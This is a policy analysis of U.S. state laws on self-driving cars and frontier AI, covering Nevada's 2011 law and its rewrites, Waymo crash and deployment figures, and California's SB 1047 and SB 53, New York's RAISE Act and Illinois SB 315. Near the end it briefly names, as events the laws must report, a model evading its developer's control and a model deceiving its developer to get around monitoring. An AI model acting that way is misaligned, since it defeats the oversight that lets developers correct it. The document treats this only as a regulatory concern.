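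Florida and California included similar lists of excluded features in their laws later in 2012. California's statute also repeated three terms of Nevada's rule on crash recorders: 30 seconds of data, a read-only format and three years of storage. These are the clearest signs of copying from Nevada, though legislators may not have done the copying. Carmakers already sold cars with the excluded features, so they had reason to request the same list in every state.

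Nevada soon began copying states that had passed their laws after it. In March 2013 the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers asked the Nevada Senate Committee on Transportation to bring the state's law into line with Florida's and California's. It wanted Nevada to require a $5 million bond for testing, as those states did, because it thought the $1 million in the DMV's rules was too low to deter hobbyists from converting cars in their garages. It also wanted carmakers to be protected from lawsuits over conversions by other companies, a protection the DMV had refused to grant the year before. Google's lobbyist took no position, saying that the company had not finished its legal analysis.

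By 2017, Nevada's statute included the list of excluded features, the $5 million requirement and the protection from lawsuits. Within a few years, the carmakers had therefore used ordinary legislation to change rules that Google had helped shape.

Nevada's legislature replaced much more of its law on self-driving cars in June 2017. Steven Hill, head of the governor's economic development office, told the Nevada Assembly Committee on Transportation that the state had led the field in 2011 but had since fallen behind. *Nevada loses its lead in driverless car arena* (Hidalgo and Richardson) lists Texas, Michigan and Florida among the states that Nevada was trying to catch. Hill's colleague Cory Hunt said the 2011 provisions were broad because the state "did not have a solid idea on what this technology was". The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) prints the deleted text beside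 the new.

| Subject | Before the 2017 law | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Technology that can drive without human control or monitoring, minus a list of driver aids | A system at level 3, 4 or 5 of an engineering scale |
| DMV's rules | Must include minimum safety standards | Optional, and may not add requirements |
| Test areas | DMV must confine tests to specified areas | No such duty |
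| Human operator | Seated and ready to take over | Not needed in a fully self-driving car that can bring itself to a safe stop |
| Driver's license | Special endorsement | Endorsement abolished |
| Security for testing | $5 million | $5 million |
| Local taxes, fees and other requirements | No statewide ban | Banned |

Supporters of this rewrite included General Motors, the carmakers' alliance and a coalition of Waymo, Uber, Lyft, Ford and Volvo, according to Transport Topics' *Autonomous Vehicles in Nevada Roll Forward With New Legislation*. Waymo had grown out of the Google project that sought the original 2011 law. That law helped the industry at first, but six years later most of it had become an obstacle, and the industry had little trouble getting those parts removed.

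Hunt also argued that the DMV's power to set safety standards belonged to the federal government. Federal law did not yet preempt that power, because NHTSA had no standard for automated driving that could trigger the 1966 preemption clause. Nevada therefore gave up a power that Congress had left to it, and the companies no longer needed federal preemption to avoid state safety standards there.

### Later revisions in California and Texas

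California kept the regulatory power that Nevada gave up. Its 2012 statute left most details to the state DMV, which adopted testing rules in 2014 and rules for cars with nobody inside in 2018. The legislature also amended the law, and Stinnesbeck reports that in 2017 alone it passed three bills that removed restrictions on applications and expanded opportunities for testing.

The DMV proposed another revision in 2025 and took comments until December 18. As Buckley and colleagues summarize the draft, a company must first test its cars in controlled conditions that resemble the roads they will use. Before testing without a driver, it must tell local authorities which roads it will use, when, and with how many cars. It must also give the highway patrol a plan explaining how officers can communicate with the car's remote operators and move the car safely. The DMV can suspend a permit on 15 days'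 notice, or immediately if public safety requires it.

Like the early rules, the draft requires companies to show before testing that they can pay $5 million in damages, and it requires cars in public use to store at least 30 seconds of data from before a crash. Almost everything else in the rules has changed, because a department can revise its own rules without waiting for the legislature. Leaving the decision on cars without drivers to the DMV reduced legislators' control but probably made the rules easier to update.

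Texas's 2017 statute let driverless cars operate without a special permit, but in 2025 the state began requiring companies to get authorization from its motor vehicle department before running driverless vehicles commercially. Buckley and colleagues still describe Texas's approach as fairly hands off, though most of their research predates the change.

Lists of recent laws can also miss changes like this one. States Newsroom's *With more self-driving cars on the road* (2025) used the legislatures' database in August to count 67 bills in 25 states that year. It listed Arizona, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada and the District of Columbia as having enacted laws but omitted Texas, whose governor had signed the permit law in June.

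### Definitions from a standards body

The engineering scale in Nevada's 2017 law comes from SAE International, a standards body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers, which published the scale as J3016 in 2014 and has revised it several times. At level 2, the car can steer and brake, but a person must supervise it constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when the car signals. At level 4, it needs no person as long as it stays within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city. Level 5 has no such limits.

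Nevada copied these definitions because the industry already used them. Hill said the state's own definitions had not kept up, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Bill would pave way for driverless car fleets in Nevada*. The 2017 law refers to the September 2016 edition of J3016 and lets the DMV adopt later editions by regulation, an arrangement Hunt compared to a building code.

The vocabulary that states now share clearly came from the standards body, SAE, rather than from the first state law, Nevada's. That law referred to artificial intelligence and satellite coordinates, but other states do not use those words and Nevada itself dropped them. NHTSA did not take the vocabulary from a state either, since it used its own scale of levels in 2013 and switched to SAE's in 2016.

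The definitions still came partly from industry, because engineers from car and technology companies help write SAE's standards. Once the states had decided to use the same document, no company had to persuade each legislature to adopt its preferred terms. SAE's revisions can also change Nevada's law without a vote by legislators, which makes the wording easy to update but lets a private body choose most of it.

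State laws are still not uniform. Buckley and colleagues call J3016 particularly influential, along with a uniform act that a national commission on state laws drafted in 2019. Under that act, a company must declare itself the legal driver of a car before anyone can register the car as self-driving. But the table in their review marks only eleven of 36 jurisdictions as using terms from either document, and whether a jurisdiction does so often depends on how recently it passed its law. States that cite the same scale can also regulate different cars, because some treat level 3 cars as fully automated while others reserve the term for levels 4 and 5.

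The Eno Center for Transportation's *Adopting and Adapting State Policies for Automated Vehicles* urges every state to adopt the same definitions, so that developers would not have to check as many as 50 sets. Uniform terms would make the laws easier to compare, but states would still have to decide how much to restrict the cars. RealClearPolicy's *25 States Have Autonomous Vehicle Laws* (2024), an opinion article, argues that the statutes already have enough in common to help avoid a patchwork. One common requirement is that a self-driving car be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a failure, for instance by pulling over and stopping. Mallinson and colleagues see fragmentation in the same body of law. The two assessments are compatible, since the states agree more on what a self-driving car is than on insurance, permits and human operators.

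### Attempts to change the rules

Carmakers and technology companies got the changes they wanted in Nevada in 2013 and 2017. Opponents of the technology have had less success in states that already allow it. In April 2025 Nevada's Senate voted 14 to 7 for a bill on self-driving vehicles, which drew letters of opposition from the self-driving industry's trade association, two trucking groups and the technology lobby TechNet (Plural, 2025). The bill expired in the Assembly the next month (FastDemocracy, *Revises provisions relating to autonomous vehicles*, 2025). In Colorado the same year, legislators voted to require a human driver in self-driving commercial vehicles, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed the measure.

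Bridgelall and Tolliver's data show a similar pattern up to 2023. Bills that passed tended to make the human driver optional, and bills that required one tended to fail. That association was statistically significant, but the one with political party was not.

Companies have had the same difficulty in states with restrictive laws. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reports that bills to expand the use of self-driving vehicles had stalled in at least eight states that year, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. Unions linked to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had campaigned against the bills over jobs, safety and local control.

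Blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one, so an early law is valuable to its supporters even if no other state copies its text. In a state that already allows driverless cars, unions that want to restrict them need a majority in both chambers and a willing governor, while in New York the companies need the same to get them allowed. Such laws can still be changed, as when Texas added a permit requirement eight years after passing its permissive law.

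Cities face a harder obstacle because many states bar them from regulating self-driving cars at all. *Are Cities Prepared for Autonomous Vehicles* (Freemark, Hudson and Zhao, 2019) found that local officials wanted to redesign their streets for the new cars but worried about interference from higher levels of government. In a state with such a ban, a city that wants to limit robotaxis must first persuade the legislature to lift it. Among self-driving laws, these bans come closest to lock-in, because they stop cities that want a different rule from making one.

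### Influence on federal law

*Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) uses the wealth, ideology and other traits of early-adopting states to predict which state policies will become federal law. The early state rules on self-driving cars have not. NHTSA's 2016 model policy resembled California's application system and included the same $5 million figure, but it was not binding, and the agency dropped it a year later. Congress has not enacted any of the broader bills that would have displaced the state rules either.

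Ideas have also passed from federal to state law. In Nevada's 2017 hearing, Hunt defended letting companies certify their own cars by pointing out that carmakers had long done so under the federal safety act. Federal guidance may also have helped spread the $5 million requirement. The table in the District's review lists that amount for eight states and the District, but one can't tell from the amount alone whether a later state took it from California, Florida or NHTSA.

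### State law in 2026

Permission to operate is the most widely adopted rule. In the June 2023 table, 23 states allowed deployment, meaning use beyond testing, although three allowed it only for commercial vehicles. Another ten states and the District allowed only testing. MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026) counted 26 states that allowed full deployment by April 2026. The two sources may define deployment differently, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

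Permission by default lets companies operate self-driving cars without the state's prior approval. In 2011, Nevada's first law instead told the DMV to write rules before the cars could run. Nevada adopted permission by default when it rewrote the law in 2017, and it and several other states still have it. Texas also adopted it in 2017 but has since withdrawn it for commercial driverless vehicles. California never adopted it.

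Bans on local rules have also lasted. The District's review lists 17 states with such bans, compared with 14 in the MultiState count mentioned earlier. The review's figure should be at least 18, because its table leaves Nevada unmarked although the state's 2017 law voids such local rules.

Requirements for financial security are even more common. Smith (2026), in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, a brief for Connecticut's legislature, counts 38 states with laws on liability coverage for operating or testing self-driving vehicles. Carmakers asked Nevada to require $5 million, partly to keep hobbyists out, and large companies can easily meet that requirement. This probably helps explain why Nevada kept the amount in a rewrite that removed most of its other conditions.

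The rules Nevada removed from its law include the first definition, the special license endorsement, the limits on where companies could test and the DMV's duty to set safety standards. All of them either restricted companies or left them unsure what the law covered. Industry pressure and changes in the technology are both possible explanations. Requiring a person in the driver's seat made sense in 2011, when Google's cars still needed occasional help, but it would have banned a robotaxi service. California also later allowed cars without drivers but kept permits and reporting, so better technology alone does not explain why Nevada removed so much.

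The District of Columbia may be the next place to choose among these models. It allows only testing, but several companies have told it they want to carry passengers. For the District's review, Buckley and colleagues interviewed cities, states and the companies that operate the cars. They then studied the laws of California, Pennsylvania and Ohio in detail because those states' oversight was more developed and suited the District better. They did not include Nevada, the first state to legislate, in this detailed study.

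## Deployment, crash and cost figures under differing state rules

By 2026, state laws on self-driving cars ranged from allowing them by default to banning them from running without a human driver. Companies say these differences hold the technology back, while critics of the early permissive laws say those laws made roads less safe. Most of the evidence on both claims comes from Waymo, which runs large driverless fleets in several states and publishes its mileage.

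### Where driverless vehicles operate

Waymo's total driverless miles grew from about 22 million by June 2024 to about 271 million by June 2026, without any new federal statute on self-driving cars. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. By September 2026, Waymo was giving about 357,000 rides a week in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

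| State | Rule for driverless service | Waymo cars, September 2026 | Driverless miles to June 2024 | To June 2025 | To June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Permits from two agencies | Over 2,100 | 6.8 million | 46.3 million | 149.5 million |
| Arizona | Permissive | Over 500 | 15.4 million | 46.4 million | 92.1 million |
| Texas | Permissive until its recent permit law | Over 450 | 14,000 | 3.2 million | 21.1 million |

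The car counts come from *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), a blog post that credits Bloomberg. The mileage figures are Waymo's own, reported by The Verge for 2024, the car site evmagz for 2025 and Waymo itself for 2026. The Texas mileage covers only Austin, and the California mileage covers only Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Herger also estimates that Waymo provides 4 million rides a month nationally, which is probably too high. He attributes 1.4 million monthly rides to the Bay Area alone, but Hubbard's figures, from company filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), show only 1.5 million for all of California in its busiest month. Scaling the California figure up to the size of the national fleet gives about 2.7 million.

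### Whether state permits slowed the cars

Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, nearly three years before the CPUC allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023. The gap is due partly to California's rules and partly to San Francisco's streets, which are harder to drive than the wide, dry roads of the Phoenix suburbs.

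The lead had almost disappeared by June 2025, when Waymo had driven nearly the same distance in California and Arizona. Over the next year it added about 103 million miles in California and 46 million in Arizona. A company will evidently go through a demanding permit process to reach a large market. California still controls the pace of expansion, since the CPUC approved service in San Diego and Sacramento only in August 2026. But service in San Diego began on the same day as in Tampa, even though Florida has permissive rules.

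Legalizing driverless cars brought little service for years. Texas legalized them in 2017, but by 2024 Waymo had driven only 14,000 driverless miles there. Nevada, the first state to legislate, was not among Waymo's markets in September 2026, although Zoox had opened a service in Las Vegas. Technical limits probably held companies back more than the law did in those states.

State rules had a clearer effect on trucks. California banned even testing self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 28, 2026. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the ban kept Aurora and Kodiak, the first two companies to receive permits, out of the state for years. Kodiak has an office in Mountain View, California, but did much of its development in Texas.

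Some trucks in Texas already run with no backup driver (Mogg, 2026, *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*). Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026 (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*). Kodiak planned to remove the safety observer from its Dallas–Houston route by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*).

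California's new permits still require a safety driver and mostly keep the trucks off roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less. The Teamsters union sued in August to have the rules repealed, arguing that the DMV had not properly studied their economic impact.

A ban stops a service within the state, but the robotaxi figures do not show that a permit requirement does. They also cannot show how many more cars California would have had if it had not required permits.

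### Comparisons with human drivers

Since 2021, a standing general order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order applies in every state, so a company cannot avoid it by operating in a permissive one. The raw reports are a poor way to compare states or companies because NHTSA does not publish them with the miles each company drove. A state with more robotaxis can have more reports even if its cars are safer.

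Waymo combines the federal reports with its own mileage and compares the result with an estimate of how often human drivers crash in the same areas. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers.

| Who made the comparison | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Result |
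|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Over 270 million, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82% fewer than human drivers |
| Waymo | Over 270 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Waymo | Over 270 million, to June 2026 | Any airbag deployed | 82% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 68% fewer |
| Hubbard, from CPUC filings | 33.3 million in California, July–September 2026 | Any contact, however minor | 6.0 per million miles, with no human comparison |

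The IIHS result is the best evidence that Waymo's advantage is not just a product of how the company measures it. IIHS found a smaller advantage than Waymo did, partly because the two count different crashes. Human drivers also leave many minor collisions unreported, which makes their record look better on any measure that includes them.

Waymo says that it had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is a 95% reduction, the human benchmark was about 58 crashes and Waymo had about three. The gap is too large to be luck, but there are too few crashes to break down by state. At the benchmark rate of about one serious crash every 4.7 million miles, human drivers would have had only four or five over the entire distance Waymo has driven in Austin.

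Austin was also the only city where IIHS found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. This is weak evidence against Texas's permissive law, because Waymo had barely begun driving there without a human by the end of 2024 and a few crashes could have produced the result. In Phoenix, where the rules were also permissive and Waymo drove many more miles, it had a lower crash rate than human drivers.

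Some of the reduction in injuries may also come from having fewer people to injure. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside, but 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, and an empty robotaxi can injure only people outside it. The effect is probably modest, because airbag deployments, which depend less on how many people are in the car, fell by the same 82%.

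Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised other limits, including that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads and that the worst crashes are too rare to compare reliably. Waymo's figures use local human crash rates, which should partly account for its choice of cities, but the figures don't show how another company's cars would do under the same rules.

The two best-known failures involved other companies, Uber in Arizona and Cruise in California.

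### The 2018 death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking during automated driving. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone.

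The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. The finding about Arizona is the strongest official support for the claim that a permissive state rule reduced safety.

A permit system like California's might not have prevented the death, however, because Uber had held a California testing permit since March 2017. A rule requiring two-person test crews, as Nevada's first regulations normally did, might have helped, since Uber had cut its crews from two people to one a few months before the crash.

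Arizona had no reporting rules, while California required companies to report each year how often their test drivers had to take over. Waymo reported an average of about 5,600 miles between takeovers for 2017. After Herzberg's death, the *New York Times* first reported, from internal documents, that Uber had been struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between takeovers in Arizona. The two companies did not count takeovers in the same way, but a regulator who saw both figures would have had reason to ask about the difference.

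After Ducey suspended Uber's testing, local prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB urged NHTSA to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, but the agency kept those assessments voluntary.

### The Cruise suspension of 2023

A serious crash occurred under California's permit system on October 2, 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

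The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. The department said Cruise had not at first shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, but Cruise disputed this. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's permission to carry paying passengers. Two months earlier, the commission had allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand throughout San Francisco over the city's objections.

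Two days after the DMV's order, Cruise stopped driverless service in every state, including Texas and Arizona, where the order had no legal force. Cruise also recalled its 950 vehicles under federal law to change the software. In September 2024, 11 months after the state acted, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi service that December.

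The case shows that a state permit can add a quick remedy to federal enforcement. NHTSA could penalize false reports and oversee a recall, but the DMV could take the cars off the road within weeks by withdrawing a permit whose conditions the company had broken. Arizona, by contrast, acted quickly against Uber only because its governor chose to.

### The San Francisco incidents of 2026

Waymo's problems in San Francisco mostly involved traffic and emergency access, which crash statistics hardly capture. During a power outage in December 2025, its cars blocked streets because they could not get through intersections without working signals. After the fireworks on July 4, 2026, dozens became stranded in the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power and had to be towed. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports no injuries.

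San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary to ask for rules on major events and emergencies. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, quotes Lurie asking for a "prove it before you deploy it" approach. Waymo replied that it had successfully served the Super Bowl and other big events in the city.

Lurie had to ask because the state, not the city, licenses robotaxis in California. San Francisco does control some access, and in 2025 the mayor had welcomed Waymo onto Market Street, which is closed to most cars (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). A city supervisor also proposed fining companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews.

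A new state rule that took effect three days before the fireworks lets police cite the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law and requires companies to report such incidents within 72 hours, or 24 for serious ones (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). Waymo also supported Mullin's federal bill on emergency response.

On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into construction zones on Bay Area freeways. The company paused its freeway service and recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to update their software, then returned to the freeways at the end of July. In November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on U.S. Route 101, and another appeared to try to get around a police traffic break. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard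 to public safety", as quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

The federal recall did not prevent the same kind of incident from happening again after the software update. The DMV could change the terms of Waymo's permit without proving a defect or waiting for another recall. Its order applied only in California, but Waymo also paused freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. As with Cruise, one state's decision affected passengers in other states.

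Also in Texas, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, according to The Verge, which notes that such delays rarely appear in the federal crash data. In Houston, a camera recorded a Waymo trying to drive the wrong way in a carpool lane. By June, Texas was adding licensing and emergency-response plans for robotaxi fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

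These incidents make state comparisons even harder. California now requires reports of traffic violations even when no crash occurs, so its record may look worse than that of a state without this requirement. The CPUC also collects figures on remote assistance, in which Waymo's staff help a car that is stuck or cannot determine how to proceed. Waymo reported 161,824 such stops in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every 100 rides.

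### What a patchwork costs

None of these figures measures what companies spend on complying with different state rules. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, reports Waymo's results together with those of other ventures and does not list state compliance separately. When companies and trade groups tell Congress that a patchwork of state rules is expensive, outsiders cannot check their estimates against published accounts.

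A useful measurement would compare the cost of several state systems with the cost of one equally strict federal rule. Otherwise, it would mix the cost of differing rules with the cost of strict ones. California's truck ban was expensive for Kodiak because it prevented the company from testing on public roads there. If every state had adopted the ban, the rules would have been uniform, but Kodiak could not have tested on public roads anywhere in the country. The differences between state rules helped the company, because it could go to Texas.

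The 2026 freeway pause roughly indicates how much a restriction can reduce ridership. Waymo's California rides fell from a peak of 330,400 a week in April to an average of about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September, after the cars returned to the freeways. Hubbard links the dip to the pause, but summer demand and a growing service area also affected the numbers. The pause was a response to safety problems, so a single national rule might have required it too.

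Differences between states would cost more if they affected the vehicle itself. A carmaker that had to install different equipment for each state would lose much of the benefit of mass production, and the 1966 clause bars states from requiring this wherever a federal standard covers the equipment. State rules on robotaxis have mostly concerned permits, insurance, reporting and emergency plans, which a company can handle without building a different car. The cost of complying depends more on the number of states than on the number of cars, so it weighs more heavily on a new company with 20 vehicles than on Waymo with almost 4,000.

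## The state frontier AI laws compared

State laws on frontier AI are too new to have a record like the one for robotaxis. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. California's first public summary of reported incidents is also due that day, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. For now, the best evidence is the wording of the laws and the bills that came before them. Legislators in all three states borrowed wording from one another.

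### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, the bill required developers to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. It barred them from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. It also required annual independent audits and reports of safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

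A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could owe up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. On a $100 million training run, the first penalty could reach $10 million.

OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta publishes the weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy) of many of its models, and it objected to being held responsible for what other people did with those copies. The final text partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but developers still had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm.

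In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the state to punish companies for actual harm instead of enforcing safety rules in advance, and to drop a proposed new regulator. In August a legislative committee limited the civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and replaced the regulator with a small board inside an existing agency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Because Anthropic made its request in writing before the matching change to the bill, this is better evidence of influence than officials' memories of Google's part in Nevada's car rules.

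The Assembly passed the final bill 48–16, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, his main reason was that the bill selected models by size instead of by how people used them, so it would have missed small models in risky settings and burdened large ones in harmless settings.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to implement the group's recommendations, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "much narrower than its predecessor" in its analysis. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 also selects models by size, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and adds a test based on the company's revenue. Newsom's main stated reason for the veto therefore does not explain why he rejected the first bill and signed the second.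 The duties had changed much more, because SB 53 had no release ban, shutdown requirement or audit.

### The three laws side by side

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training one and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

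The table compares the texts of California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
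| Published safety framework | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; anonymous internal channel | No section on them | No retaliation; anonymous internal channel |
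| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Filing with the state | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Federal rules the state may accept instead | Equivalent incident reporting | Equivalent incident reporting | Equivalent incident reporting and audits |

The framework covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. None of the laws sets a minimum level of safety. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and violates the law if it breaks its published framework, so a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. New York's requirement for detail leaves somewhat less room for vague promises, but a detailed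 framework can still be weak.

Developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but in all three states the penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has almost no revenue would therefore have these duties without facing the penalties.

California's law includes a clause that yields to federal law wherever federal law preempts it, which adds little because the Supremacy Clause already has that effect. The provisions on equivalent federal rules matter more. In California and New York, a developer could satisfy the incident-reporting requirement by following a federal rule that the state had approved as at least as strict. In Illinois, following an approved federal rule could satisfy the whole act, but only if the rule also required independent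 audits. If a federal law required companies to publish frameworks but not to hire auditors, and had no preemption clause, Illinois's act would still bind them.

California and Illinois also limit local regulation of frontier AI. California voids local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk if a city or county adopted them in 2025 or later, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Many states also bar local rules for self-driving cars, and cities have found those bans hard to undo. The AI bans matter less to cities, because few would try to regulate the training of frontier models, while many want a say over robotaxis on their streets.

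### How New York's law changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The text it passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

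The sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, did not accept this at first. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that they won back the 72-hour deadline, the stronger wording on frameworks and a new state office to oversee the law. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19 on the understanding that the legislature would replace it, and signed the replacement on March 27, 2026. The original was set to take effect 90 days after signing, on March 19, so it was apparently in force for about a week before the replacement postponed the law to January 1, 2027.

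| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in revenue for the main duties |
| Unsafe models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Theft of model weights | Report if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Report if it results in death or injury |
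| Harm that counts as catastrophic | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50, or more than $1 billion |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Regulator | Attorney general and the homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues |

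Most of the changes weakened the act, though the lower casualty threshold, which also came from California, made it cover more events. Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the original would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That criticism fits the release ban, which left courts to decide what "unreasonable risk" meant, but not the requirement to report stolen weights, since a theft is easier to identify than most of the events that remained on the list.

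In January 2026 the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, compared the two states' texts and found that the "industry-friendly provisions transplanted" into New York's law matched California's by about 95%. The figure covers only the passages the reporter put in that category, and he does not explain in the article how he measured the match. The figure for the whole act would be lower, because New York's sections on the new office, company filings and fees have no counterpart in SB 53. Still, one set of definitions is clearly a copy of the other, because they match almost word for word over several pages.

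The same article described the revised reporting duty as documentation after a disaster, which is mostly right but overstates the change. The duty still covers one kind of event in which nobody has been hurt. This is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

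### Where Illinois's text came from

Illinois legislators began 2026 with separate bills. In February, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). It followed California's SB 53 so closely that it included an "ILCompute", modeled on CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 proposes. Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (Illinois General Assembly), had a different structure and called for third-party audits of large developers. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, took its title and framework from the same source as SB 3312 and included audits like those in HB 4705, but left out the computing cluster.

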